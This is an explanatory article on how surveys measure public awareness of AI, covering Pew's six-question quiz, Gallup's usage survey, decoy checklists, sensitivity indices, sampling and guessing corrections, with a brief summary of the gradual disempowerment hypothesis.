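# Surveys of public awareness of AI in everyday decisions

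## What it means to know that AI is involved

Surveys of public awareness of artificial intelligence (AI) measure whether people know that AI systems are involved in the services they use and the decisions organisations make about them. A person can know that AI is involved in a particular service or decision without knowing how the system works. Polling companies, government departments and academic researchers run these surveys, which cover uses ranging from shopping and news feeds to hiring, lending, policing, health care and welfare benefits. Some questions have a correct answer, while others record only what people say they have heard.

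Measured awareness of AI depends heavily on the question asked. In its Public Engagement Survey of November 2025 to March 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2026), found that 97% of adults said they were at least aware of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with The Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, found that 18% of UK adults had heard of one government use of AI, assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. The year between the two surveys explains little of the gap, because DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) had already described awareness of AI as nearly universal among people online in the summer of 2024.

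### Five kinds of awareness

A woman might apply for a mortgage at a bank where an AI tool estimates whether she will repay. She has probably heard of AI, which is enough to include her in the 97% figure. In its paper questionnaire, DSIT asked people how much, if anything, they had known about AI before that day, and one of the five answers was "Hardly anything but I've heard of this". Anyone who ticked that box was, on the face of it, aware of AI. Knowledge beyond the name varies much more by age. Among people aged 16 to 19, 84% said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, against 48% of those aged 55 to 64 and 9% of those aged 85 or over.

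She may also recognise that lending is the sort of business that uses AI. Pollsters measure this general knowledge in two ways. They can ask whether she has heard of the use, which gives unchecked, self-reported awareness, such as the 18% figure for welfare. Or they can set a recognition test, a question with a correct answer. One item in *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, a quiz by the US pollster Pew Research Center, requires the reader to pick out the customer-service feature that uses AI from a list that includes a page of frequently asked questions and a feedback survey.

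She could pass that test and still not know whether the bank ran the tool on her own application. It is hard to poll people on whether AI took part in a particular decision about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about personal experience only for chatbots and large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products). It left out other uses, such as loan decisions, because people would probably find it difficult to say whether they had experienced them. That seems right, since a pollster who asked anyway would mostly collect guesses and couldn't check them unless the bank opened its records.

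Even if the bank tells her that AI was involved, she may not understand whether the tool refused her outright or produced a score for a member of staff to weigh, or what data it used. The available figures on understanding are more general. DSIT's 2024 survey found that a majority of adults could explain the term AI at least to some extent, while seven in ten said they knew only a little or nothing about how AI systems are trained. Neither finding shows whether the bank's customer can understand her own refusal, because she could know a good deal about training and still not know which part of her application counted against her.

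Finally, she may sense that her own influence has changed. Perhaps explaining a gap in her employment, or threatening to take her business elsewhere, gets her less than it once did. She might feel this strongly without any of the knowledge described above, and blame the branch manager, or she might know exactly how the scoring works and feel that nothing has changed. Because this sense concerns power rather than information, good scores on the information questions are evidence about it only if somebody shows that the two are correlated.

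News coverage can easily confuse these kinds of awareness. *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, reports a Gallup survey in which 64% of Americans did not realise that they use products containing AI. Jones took this to indicate that AI had not reached the general public as quickly as it had advanced. But the same article reports that nearly all Americans use such products every week. By that measure, AI is already in widespread use, and public recognition of it lags behind.

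Many more people can also suspect that AI is used than know of a specific use. Over half of the public in the 2024 DSIT survey thought that public services already used AI at least sometimes. The survey in which 18% had heard of its use in assessing welfare claims took place only a few months later. People can believe that the government uses AI somewhere and still have no particular reason to think of it when they submit their own claim.

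### Why the definition of AI decides the result

All of these measures rely on some agreement about what AI is, but there is little. *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter on British social attitudes, states that the term has no agreed definition. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans to choose from ten options what they first think of on hearing the term, 20% chose robotic automation, 13% tools that generate text and 10% customer support chatbots. The question was still open enough in February 2026 for Pew Research Center to survey 5,119 US adults about it for *What do Americans think AI is* (2026).

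For a survey of nearly 4,000 US adults in late 2024, Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Anyone applying this definition has to decide which tasks normally require human intelligence, and the answer changes as machines take over more of them. For example, finding a route through an unfamiliar city once required a person with a map, but many people would now call it something that phones do.

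The difficulty is sharper for official decisions. Software in a benefits office might check each claim against a fixed list of rules. Clerks used to do this by reading and judging, so the software arguably counts as AI under Gallup's wording. In December 2022, Pew Research Center (2023) described AI to its respondents as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". Software that follows a fixed list of rules doesn't learn, so it arguably falls outside this description. A claimant who insists that no AI touched her case would then be wrong under Gallup's definition but right under Pew's.

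Broader wordings cover more technology and so more users. According to the New Straits Times (2018), an earlier survey by Gallup and Northeastern University treated AI as any technology that can perform a task as humans do, and found that about five in six Americans used a product or service featuring it. Read literally, that definition includes dishwashers. The choice of what to include matters just as much when statisticians make it after the survey. DSIT reports that 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. That figure includes tools that produce text or images and workplace systems that act on their own, but excludes voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which DSIT tabulated separately as AI that 54% of adults had used.

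Researchers can spare respondents from having to decide what counts as AI by asking about specific uses. The Ada Lovelace survey did this for eight uses, and an earlier wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), also asked about different uses separately. A survey can name specific uses and still give a general definition. NatCen, which carried out the 2024 fieldwork, confirms in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that respondents read a definition before they answered, but they did not have to apply it because the researchers told them that every technology on the list uses AI to some degree. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* describes an intermediate approach from an earlier US survey, in which each respondent read a definition followed by five applications drawn at random from a list of 14.

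A question that names a use of AI tells respondents that AI is involved, so their answers cannot show whether they would have noticed it unprompted. The overall impression of public awareness also depends on which uses the researchers list. The survey that produced the 18% figure for welfare assessments also found that 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, so a journalist could accurately report either low or high awareness.

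The 97% figure is at the opposite extreme. The DSIT paper questionnaire doesn't define AI until the question after the one on awareness. The figure therefore means that 97% of adults know of something called AI, whatever each of them understands by the term.

### How to read the polls

Both British figures come from samples designed to represent the whole population. The Ada Lovelace survey used NatCen's probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling so that the results can be projected to a population. DSIT did not use a panel, but wrote to 83,694 addresses drawn at random from the Royal Mail's files and got usable answers from 30,698 people. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes an American panel comparable to NatCen's, which Pew Research Center recruits by sampling home addresses at random across the United States,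 giving nearly every adult a chance of selection.

The response rate is the share of people invited who take part. For the Ada Lovelace survey, NatCen invited 5,650 panel members and 3,513 completed it, a rate of 62%. DSIT estimates that 21% of adults at the sampled addresses responded. The two rates are not comparable, because panel members have already agreed to take surveys and the 62% leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel. A rate of 21% is respectable for a survey that invites people by post; the energy department, DESNZ, got an estimated 8.2% in winter 2025.

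A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if nonrespondents differ from respondents on what the survey measures. In surveys about AI they plausibly do, because people with no interest in technology have less reason to fill in a form about it. DSIT posted paper questionnaires to some households, including those where it expected every resident to be 65 or over, and NatCen interviewed 222 people by telephone. Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that its findings probably underrepresent people with few digital skills. If those people also know less about AI, true awareness is somewhat lower than the published figures.

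Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the make-up of the sample matches that of the population. The Ada Lovelace survey included extra people who had low incomes, had few digital skills, or were Black or Asian, so that there would be enough of them to analyse. If a group makes up 6% of the population and 12% of a sample, each member's answers get a weight of one half. The method works for traits such as age and region, where official statistics supply a target, but not for curiosity about AI, which no census records.

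The margin of error accounts for chance differences between a sample and the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That comes to ±1.3 percentage points for the 18% and ±0.2 points for the 97%. Weighting widens both somewhat. Margins are larger for small groups. The Ada Lovelace sample included 198 Black respondents, and for an answer that half of them give, the margin is about 7 points. The 95% means that if pollsters repeated the survey 100 times and calculated an interval each time, they would expect about 95 of the intervals to contain the true value. The margin doesn't account for odd wording or for the people who never replied, so the small margin on the 97% doesn't make up for how undemanding the question was.

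A "not sure" option can change results by more than any of these margins. When DSIT asked about the benefits of AI, "Don't know" was the most common answer among people aged 85 or over, at 37%. The awareness question on DSIT's paper form had no such box, so an unsure person had to choose a level of knowledge or leave the question blank. In a recognition test with four choices, if 40% of people know the answer and the rest guess at random, a quarter of the guessers will be right, which adds 15 points for a published score of 55%. A "not sure" option removes much of that inflation, but some people who half know the answer and would have picked it choose "not sure" instead, so the score can be too low.

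### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

Interest in what people notice about AI comes partly from a hypothesis about the long run. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover or a plot by AI. On their account, these systems serve people tolerably well today because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and thought, the systems no longer need people, and voting and buying lose influence too. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and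 public opinion, and the end state could be effectively irreversible. People might not notice the loss, because institutions have always depended on them and this dependence is hard to recognise when no one has seen its absence. Prosperity could also hide the loss, since the economy might grow fast while people direct less of it, and elections might continue while deciding less. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the harm to be of kinds that people cannot easily conceptualise or recognise in advance.

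Kulveit and colleagues support this with reasoning about incentives and with historical comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens, not with a measured trend. They also think noticing the change would not be enough, since people might see it clearly and still fail to coordinate against pressures that reinforce one another. To detect the process, they suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the balance of human and AI work in widely consumed media, and the complexity of legislation. Public awareness is not on their list. Anyone who wanted to add it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured directly, would first have to show that people who know where AI is used are more likely to notice when their own influence shrinks.

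## Tests with a correct answer: quizzes and checklists

People's own accounts of what they know about AI are a weak measure of their awareness, so researchers also test whether people can recognize which products use it. These tests have two formats. In a quiz, respondents choose the one option on a short list that uses AI. In a checklist, they tick every product they think uses it. Some researchers add decoys, items that make little or no use of AI, to catch people who tick everything.

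### Pew's six questions

Pew Research Center gave its six-question quiz to 11,004 US adults between 12 and 18 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks earlier, so the results show what Americans knew just before chatbots like it became everyday tools.

Each question named an area of life and offered four options in random order, one of them correct, with "not sure" as a fifth. For email, the correct answer was categorising a message as spam, and the wrong ones were marking a message as read once the user opens it, sending a message at a scheduled time, and sorting messages by time and date. Pew asked people to answer off the top of their heads and to select "not sure" if they didn't know. The table gives the percentage of adults who chose the right option, a wrong one, or "not sure".

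| Area | Correct option | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health products | Fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep | 68 | 10 | 22 |
| Customer service | Chatbot that answers questions immediately | 65 | 14 | 20 |
| Online shopping | Recommendations based on previous purchases | 64 | 15 | 20 |
| Devices in the home | Camera that sends an alert about an unrecognised person | 62 | 16 | 21 |
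| Music | Playlist recommendation | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| Email | Categorising a message as spam | 51 | 22 | 27 |

At least half of adults got each of the six questions right, but only 30% got all six. Another 38% got three to five right, and 31% got two or fewer. The average was 3.7 correct answers.

The scores in the table depend partly on the wrong options, so they don't simply rank how well people know each use. In the health question, the wrong options were a thermometer placed under the tongue, a home COVID-19 test and a device that measures blood oxygen. None of them sounds much like AI, and only 10% of people chose any of them. In the email question, 13% chose scheduled sending, which sounds more like AI because a computer acts while its user is elsewhere. The email score was 17 points lower than the health score, with 12 points due to more wrong answers and 5 to more "not sure" answers.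 More people would probably have picked the spam filter if Pew had listed it alongside a thermometer.

All six questions are about conveniences, and none covers hiring, lending, policing or benefits. Someone could answer all six correctly without suspecting that software might rank her job application. Pew did not intend the questions as a full list of the places where people encounter AI.

Of the panel members Pew invited, 88% took part, but the overall response rate was about 4% after multiplying by the rates at earlier stages. Only 12% of people had responded to the recruitment surveys, 71% of those invited then agreed to join the panel, and 49% of those who joined were still active by December 2022. Pew weighted the sample to match the population on education, frequency of internet use and other traits, and supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. Both steps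 matter for this quiz because people who seldom go online scored much worse.

The figures are now almost four years old. In August 2026, Pew Research Center was still comparing visitors who took the quiz on its website with the December 2022 average. Pew has continued to survey its panel about AI, most recently in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026). By June 2025 it had asked its separate question, on how often people interact with AI, three more times, according to Pew Research Center (2025). It is unclear whether Pew or anyone else has given the six quiz questions to a national sample again. The scores are therefore best read as a record of 2022, and they don't show how much Americans have learned since.

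### Who scored well, and how they felt about AI

Among demographic factors, scores varied most by education and income. In the Pew Research Center survey, 53% of people with a postgraduate degree got all six questions right, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less. Among upper-income adults, 52% did, compared with 15% of lower-income adults. Lower-income people are more likely to claim means-tested benefits, so low awareness may be concentrated among the people who would gain most from knowing how officials assess a claim.

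People aged 30 to 49 scored best, with 38% answering all six questions correctly, compared with 35% of those under 30 and 18% of those 65 and over. Adults under 30 did best on some questions. For example, 75% of them identified the customer service chatbot, compared with 45% of the oldest group. More men than women got all six right (38% against 23%). Scores did not differ meaningfully by political party.

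Pew also asked people how much they had heard or read about AI, so self-reported awareness can be compared with test scores. The two are clearly but loosely related. People who had heard a lot averaged 4.7 correct answers, and those who had heard nothing at all averaged 1.4, slightly below the 1.5 expected from guessing on every question. But more than half of those who had heard a lot missed at least one question, and 13% got two or fewer right.

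Adults who scored higher on the quiz were less likely to be worried about AI, which matters to anyone hoping to use awareness as a sign that people are noticing a loss of influence. Among those who got all six questions right, 31% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those who got two or fewer right. High scorers were also more likely to be more excited than concerned (21% versus 12%). Each group contained thousands of people, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap in concern. Taking the quiz cannot have caused it either, because respondents answered the question about concern first.

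High scorers were richer and better educated, and Pew compared the groups without adjusting for either trait, so the gap doesn't show that learning about AI makes people less worried. A graduate in a secure job may worry less about AI for reasons unrelated to recognising a spam filter. Even among high scorers, concern outweighed excitement, and nearly half felt both equally.

Still, if recognising AI in everyday products made people feel that they were losing influence, the high scorers should have been the more concerned group, and they were not. The question about concern may have been too broad to pick up such a feeling, because a person can like her playlists and resent the software that screens her job applications. In that case, a quiz about playlists is also a poor way to identify people who feel as she does. Pew described awareness of common uses as a first step towards public engagement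 with debates about AI's proper role, which may be right, but this survey did not measure any later step.

### Allowing for guesses

Lucky guesses inflate scores on questions with four options, but a formula can correct for them. If a share *k* of people know the answer and everyone else guesses blindly, the share who answer correctly is *c* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*c* − 0.25)/0.75. For the spam question, *k* is (0.51 − 0.25)/0.75, which means that, on that assumption, only about 35% of American adults knew that spam filters use AI.

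The assumption overstates guessing, because 27% of respondents said they were not sure instead of guessing. A milder correction treats only wrong answers as evidence of guessing. Someone guessing at random picks a wrong option three times out of four, so if 22% guessed wrongly, about another 7% guessed correctly. Subtracting that 7% from the correct answers leaves 44% who knew. The same method gives 65% for fitness trackers and 50% for playlist recommendations.

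Even this probably subtracts too much. Blind guesses would have been spread evenly over the options, yet 13% of people chose scheduled sending and only 4% chose sorting by time and date. Most of the 13% presumably believed, mistakenly, that scheduling uses AI, and so weren't guessing. Since only 4% chose sorting, blind guesses can account for at most 4 points of the correct answers, and subtracting those leaves 47%. None of these formulas accounts for people who had never thought about spam filters and reached the answer by ruling out the other three options. A figure in the forties therefore seems more plausible than 35%, if it is taken to include some people who worked out the answer on the spot.

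Knowledge was also very unevenly spread, with people tending to recognise either all of these uses or hardly any. If getting one question right had no bearing on getting the others right, the share of people with a perfect score would be the product of the six rates, 0.68 × 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.62 × 0.57 × 0.51, or about 5%. The actual share was 30%. Pew also found that 31% of people had two or fewer correct answers, about twice the 16% expected if the answers were independent.

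Some of that clustering may reflect a habit of answering "not sure" rather than a lack of knowledge. At most 20% of adults can have answered "not sure" to every question, because no more than 20% did so on the chatbot question. If 20% did, and everyone else's answers were independent, about 16% of adults would have got all six right. That is three times the original 5% but only about half of what Pew observed, so the habit cannot account for all of the clustering.

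Pew's six-question quiz had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. This statistic measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Pew also fitted a statistical model to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates people with more knowledge from people with less. All six questions were fairly easy. The hardest was about spam, and the model's estimates imply that a person of average awareness has about an even chance of answering it correctly, while a person one standard deviation above average has about a 90% chance. The quiz is therefore best at telling apart people slightly below the average. It reveals little about differences among the 30% who got everything right, some of whom might have missed a question about credit scoring. If knowledge has grown since 2022, more people would now get a perfect score, and the quiz would miss part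 of the improvement.

### Checklists without decoys

A checklist removes the hint that exactly one option is correct. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used one in *Artificial intelligence*, their 2019 report on American attitudes. In June 2018 they showed respondents ten technologies and asked which, if any, use AI. They didn't define AI in the question because they wanted to find out what people understood by the term. Other respondents, chosen at random, saw the same list with "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" in place of AI. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. Roughly 500 people saw each term, so the margin of error for any one item is at least 4 points.

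Majorities said AI is used in social robots (64%), virtual assistants (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and autonomous drones (54%). Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. The recognised technologies move on their own or talk, while the others return results on a screen. This pattern fits with Zhang (2021), *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms. People would then probably also overlook the software that assesses a loan or a benefit claim, since it has no voice or body.

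Zhang and Dafoe considered two other explanations in *Artificial intelligence*. One is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it becomes commonplace. The other is inattention. Among people who saw the version about robotics, only 68% said that industrial robots use robotics, even though the name suggests the answer. Zhang and Dafoe also confirmed that people who spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes blank. If about a third of respondents were not reading carefully, then 63% for virtual assistants is close to the highest score possible for any item. But inattention doesn't explain why search scored lower than smart speakers, because the same people saw both.

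The more serious problem is that all ten technologies use AI or machine learning, so a person who ticked every box without reading would have got a perfect score. The results therefore can't separate what people know from how readily they tick boxes. They also don't show a trend when compared with Pew's quiz. Fewer than half of Americans linked Netflix or Amazon recommendations with AI in 2018, and 64% picked product recommendations in Pew's 2022 quiz, but Pew's respondents knew that one of the four options had to be right.

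Researchers also have to be careful that what respondents read before a test doesn't give away the answers. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) lists 14 applications used as examples of AI elsewhere in the 2018 survey. They include blocking spam email and predicting what a person is likely to buy online, which are two of the answers in Pew's quiz. A survey that includes both such a list and a recognition test should therefore put the test first.

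*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) includes a more recent checklist. The study tested whether cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point follow an algorithm's advice too readily when they identify aircraft. It compared 236 cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 people from nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was aged 25 or under and had some university education. In the background questions, respondents answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether each of nine applications uses AI. The applications included translation, photo sorting, a self-driving car, customer service chatbots, targeted advertisements and search engines, and again there were no decoys.

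Kahn and colleagues report an average score from 0 to 1 rather than results for each application. The average was 0.58 for the cadets and 0.43 for the comparison group. The score measures use as well as recognition, because respondents got credit for an application only if they had used it and also thought it used AI. A cadet who knew that self-driving cars use AI but had never ridden in one got no credit for that application. The groups are also hard to compare because they were surveyed three years apart, and chatbots spread during that time. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the average person's knowledge changed much over those years, though they accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' lead.

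Unusually, the study also allows a comparison of knowledge with behaviour. Kahn and colleagues combined the checklist with questions on programming, news exposure and technical facts to form an index of AI background. After they controlled for cadet status, age, sex and skill at the task, the index did not detectably predict who would switch to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice. This is modest evidence, because the index is a broad measure and the task was narrow, but it is a reason not to assume that people who know more about AI are less easily misled by it.

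### Hits and false alarms

*Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that shows the value of decoys. It covered 4,006 people aged 18 to 75 in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden, and was carried out in June 2021, before Pew's. Respondents came from an online volunteer panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and 40% had a university degree, so they were probably more at ease with technology than the general population.

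Respondents saw a list of applications and marked those that might contain AI. About half chose facial recognition apps, and similar shares chose content and product recommendations, search engines, navigation apps and ride-sharing apps. But 32.6% also chose calculators and 26.3% chose text editors, while 7.2% said that none of the items contained AI. The calculator answers suggest that some of those who chose facial recognition apps would have marked almost any digital tool, so the share who chose these apps may overstate how many Europeans can recognise AI in them.

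Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell one thing from another, offers a way to put a number on this. Ticking an item that does use AI is a hit, and ticking a decoy is a false alarm. The sensitivity index, written *d*′, compares the two rates:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The hit rate for facial recognition apps is about 50%, which gives 0. The false alarm rate for calculators is 32.6%, which gives −0.45. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a *d*′ of about 0.45. A *d*′ of 0 would mean people tick both items equally often and so cannot tell them apart.

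A *d*′ of 0.45 is low. Under the theory's usual assumptions, someone with that sensitivity who had to pick which of the two uses AI would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With text editors as the decoy, *d*′ rises to about 0.63.

Unlike a plain score, *d*′ does not improve when people tick items indiscriminately. Another population might be more willing to call things AI but no better at telling which things are, with 67% ticking facial recognition and 50% ticking calculators. A newspaper could report that this population's awareness was 17 points higher, but *d*′ would be 0.44, practically unchanged.

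The figure of 0.45 is imprecise because the published share for facial recognition is "half". If the true value lay anywhere between 45% and 55%, *d*′ could be as low as 0.33 or as high as 0.58. More importantly, psychologists normally calculate *d*′ for one person over many trials, whereas this calculation uses a whole group's rates on two items. Very different populations can produce the same two rates. Perhaps everybody has a faint sense that facial recognition is more AI-like than arithmetic. Or perhaps a well-informed 17% can distinguish the two perfectly, while the other 83% guess, ticking each item 39% of the time. To find out which is nearer the truth, researchers would have to count each respondent's hits and false alarms separately, using a list with several decoys.

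The decoys are also ambiguous. Scantamburlo and colleagues describe calculators and text editors as having "more limited AI applications", not as free of AI. They had told respondents that AI means computer systems performing tasks that usually require intelligence. Long division fits that definition, so a respondent who took it literally could reasonably have ticked the calculator. They classed their awareness measures as self-reports and added that a rigorous test of knowledge would need its own method.

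### Answer keys that go out of date

Every recognition test depends on an answer key that lists what does and does not use AI, and this key can become outdated as companies change their products. The distinction can also be subtle, as with thermostats. Gallup counted self-learning thermostats among products with elements of AI in a 2017 survey. In Pew's 2022 quiz, programming a thermostat to change the temperature at certain times was a wrong answer, which 8% of people chose. Both classifications are right, because a self-learning thermostat learns its owner's habits, while a programmed one follows a timetable. But some of the 8% may have owned a self-learning thermostat and read the option too quickly.

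Other wrong options in the quiz have become harder to count as wrong since 2022. Some online shops now use AI to summarise customer reviews, and some music services have a shuffle mode that adds recommended songs. Text editors, a wrong option in the European study, often come with AI tools that draft and rewrite text. The correct answers were also open to dispute. Pew's own description of AI required learning, but many customer service chatbots in 2022 gave fixed replies to expected questions and did not learn.

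With an outdated answer key, scores could even fall because people had become more observant. If Pew repeated its quiz today and marked it by the 2022 key, a shopper who had noticed the AI summaries above the customer reviews might pick "product reviews" and lose a mark she would have won in 2022.

To limit errors from a disputed or outdated answer key, researchers can ask several specialists to classify every item independently just before the fieldwork, and drop any item they disagree on. They can also describe what a device does instead of naming it, for example "a thermostat that follows the times you set". When they repeat a test, they can publish the scores under both the old key and the new one, and base any claim about change only on items whose correct answer has stayed the same. They should publish the date of the key next to the results, as they already do with the date of the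 fieldwork.

It is hard to choose decoys that will never contain AI. A thermometer placed under the tongue is unlikely ever to contain it, but only 3% of Pew's respondents wrongly picked that option, and a decoy that so few people pick does little to identify those who tick answers at random. The most useful decoys are plausible pieces of software, which are also the products most likely to acquire AI features. As those features spread, "yes" becomes the right answer for nearly every kind of product, and this type of test will become less useful for measuring what people know.

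### Women and the "not sure" option

Women were more likely than men to answer "not sure" on all six of Pew Research Center's questions. Pew notes that earlier research on science and political knowledge found the same. This matters when comparing men's and women's scores, because a group that guesses instead of answering "not sure" will tend to score higher.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 men and 60 out of 100 women know an answer. The other 40 men all guess blindly and 10 are right, so the men score 70%. Of the other 40 women, 20 say they are not sure and 20 guess, 5 of them correctly, so the women score 65%. The 5-point gap comes entirely from willingness to guess. The correction that uses wrong answers subtracts a third of each group's wrong answers from its correct ones. The men gave 30 wrong answers and the women 15, so both groups return to 60%.

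The correction works less well when people partly know the answer. If the guesses in this example were right half the time, men would score 80% and women 70%, and the correction would reduce the gap only from 10 points to about 7, which would still be due to differences in confidence.

Guessing probably explains part of the gender gap in Pew's quiz, but not all of it. Women averaged 3.3 correct answers and men 4.0, a difference of about 12 percentage points per question. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so for guessing alone to produce that difference, women would have to answer "not sure" nearly 50 points more often than men. That is impossible, because only about 22% of all answers were "not sure". If guesses were half-informed and right half the time, a difference of about 24 points would be enough, which is conceivable but large. Surveys also don't always find that women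 are less confident. In the European survey by Scantamburlo and colleagues, 55% of men rated their own knowledge of AI as low or non-existent, compared with 43% of women.

The simplest remedy is to publish the shares of right, wrong and "not sure" answers separately for men and women, so that readers can see how much of any gap comes from mistakes. Pollsters can also ask everyone who says "not sure" for a best guess, recorded separately, or leave the option out for a random half of the sample. If the gap between men and women is smaller in that half, the reduction measures how much of the gap came from reluctance to guess. Checklists need a similar precaution, since an empty box can mean "this does not use AI" or "I don't know". Kahn and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for a separate answer on each application.

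## What people say they use, compared with what they use

Recognition tests cover products in general, but pollsters can also ask people about their own past week. They ask a person whether she has used AI, then whether she has used particular products that they believe contain it. If she answers no and then yes, they count her as unaware. Lucky guesses matter less here, because most people know whether they have watched a streaming service. But the pollsters still have to decide which products contain AI, and respondents may not interpret the first question as intended. Someone can know that software picks the films on her home screen and still not think of watching one as using AI.

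### The Gallup and Telescope study

The 64% that Jones reported in Semafor comes from a survey by Gallup (2025), which questioned 3,975 members of its probability panel online between 26 November and 4 December 2024. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese) reports that 36% of adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not and 14% were not sure. Gallup also asked about six common kinds of product. Over the same week, 87% had used a weather app or website, 83% a streaming service, 82% a shopping app or website, 81% social media, 81% a navigation app and 50% a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. In all, 99% had used at least one of the six, and 83% had used at least four.

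The 64% combines people who said no with people who were not sure. Grouping them is questionable, because a person who says she isn't sure has made no false claim. She may suspect that some of her apps use AI without knowing which.

Among adults who said they had not used AI that week, half had used five or six of the products on Gallup's list, and another 37% had used three or four. So about 44% of all adults said they had not used AI in a week when they had used at least three of the products.

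Whether they were wrong depends on whether everything on the list counts as AI, as Gallup assumed. That assumption is weakest for weather apps. Forecasts have long come from simulations that apply the laws of physics to the atmosphere and don't need machine learning, although forecasters now use AI models too. The assumption is stronger for social media, since the big platforms use software that learns from people's behaviour to rank what they see. Streaming services use AI to recommend films, but a viewer who searches for a title by name hardly uses it.

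Gallup's figures allow a rough check on how much the result depends on this assumption. Someone who used five of the six products must have used AI if at least two of the six count as AI, because she left only one unused. Someone who used three is certain to have used AI only if at least four count. The table shows the minimum share of all adults who wrongly said no, depending on how many products count as AI.

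| Products that count as AI | Adults who said no and were wrong (at least) |
|---|---|
| All six | 49% |
| Any four | 44% |
| Any two | 25% |
| Voice assistants only | about 18% |

Even if only voice assistants count as AI, more than one adult in six gave a wrong answer. The combined figures for each group imply that about 51% of people who had spoken to Siri, Alexa or a similar assistant that week said they had used an AI-enabled product, 35% said they had not and 13% were not sure. Only about 21% of everyone else said yes, so people were not answering at random.

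The study can also overstate awareness. Chatbots such as ChatGPT were not among the six products, but many who said yes were surely thinking of them. Someone who had just used ChatGPT would count as aware even if she had no idea that her shopping app used AI. The 36% is the share of people who could think of at least one AI product they had used, and some of them may not have recognized any of the others.

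Differences between groups are hard to interpret. Among people aged 18 to 29, 46% reported using AI, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Among people with a degree, 47% did, compared with 31% of those without. Younger people and graduates may recognise AI more readily, or they may use more of the products that everyone recognises as AI. On Pew's quiz, the under-30s scored slightly lower than people in their thirties and forties, which suggests that differences in use explain much of the age gap.

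Maese also reports that people who said they had used AI were generally more positive about its likely effects than people who said they had not, except for its effect on the spread of false information. Similarly, high scorers on Pew's quiz were less worried. Maese's finding is weak evidence about whether recognising AI makes people feel less in control, because people who like AI are more likely to seek it out and remember using it.

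Telescope, Gallup's partner in the study, says it works with government and business on problems that arise from innovation, such as jobs lost to AI. It also says it is building products, including a tradable "offset" to help communities affected by technology. Gallup calls Telescope a partner in its article and press release but does not say who paid for the study. Telescope's chief executive, Eric Braverman, said the findings showed an urgent need to advance public understanding of AI, so the organisation had some interest in the survey finding low awareness. This is no reason to distrust the fieldwork, which used a random sample with a margin of error of 2.6 points, but the headline deserves scrutiny because "don't realize" is a stronger claim than the answers support.

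### Do people report more AI because they recognise more of it?

Since December 2022, Pew has asked Americans, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the answers from all five surveys. The table shows percentages of adults and combines some answer categories.

| Survey | Several times a day or more | Once a day to several times a week | Less often |
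|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 27 | 28 | 44 |
| February 2024 | 22 | 27 | 50 |
| August 2024 | 27 | 30 | 43 |
| June 2025 | 31 | 32 | 38 |
| February 2026 | 36 | 30 | 34 |

The share of people who report frequent interaction with AI rose by 9 points in just over three years, and the share in the lowest category fell by 10. People may have become better at noticing AI in products they already used. They may also have started using chatbots, which are easy to recognize as AI.

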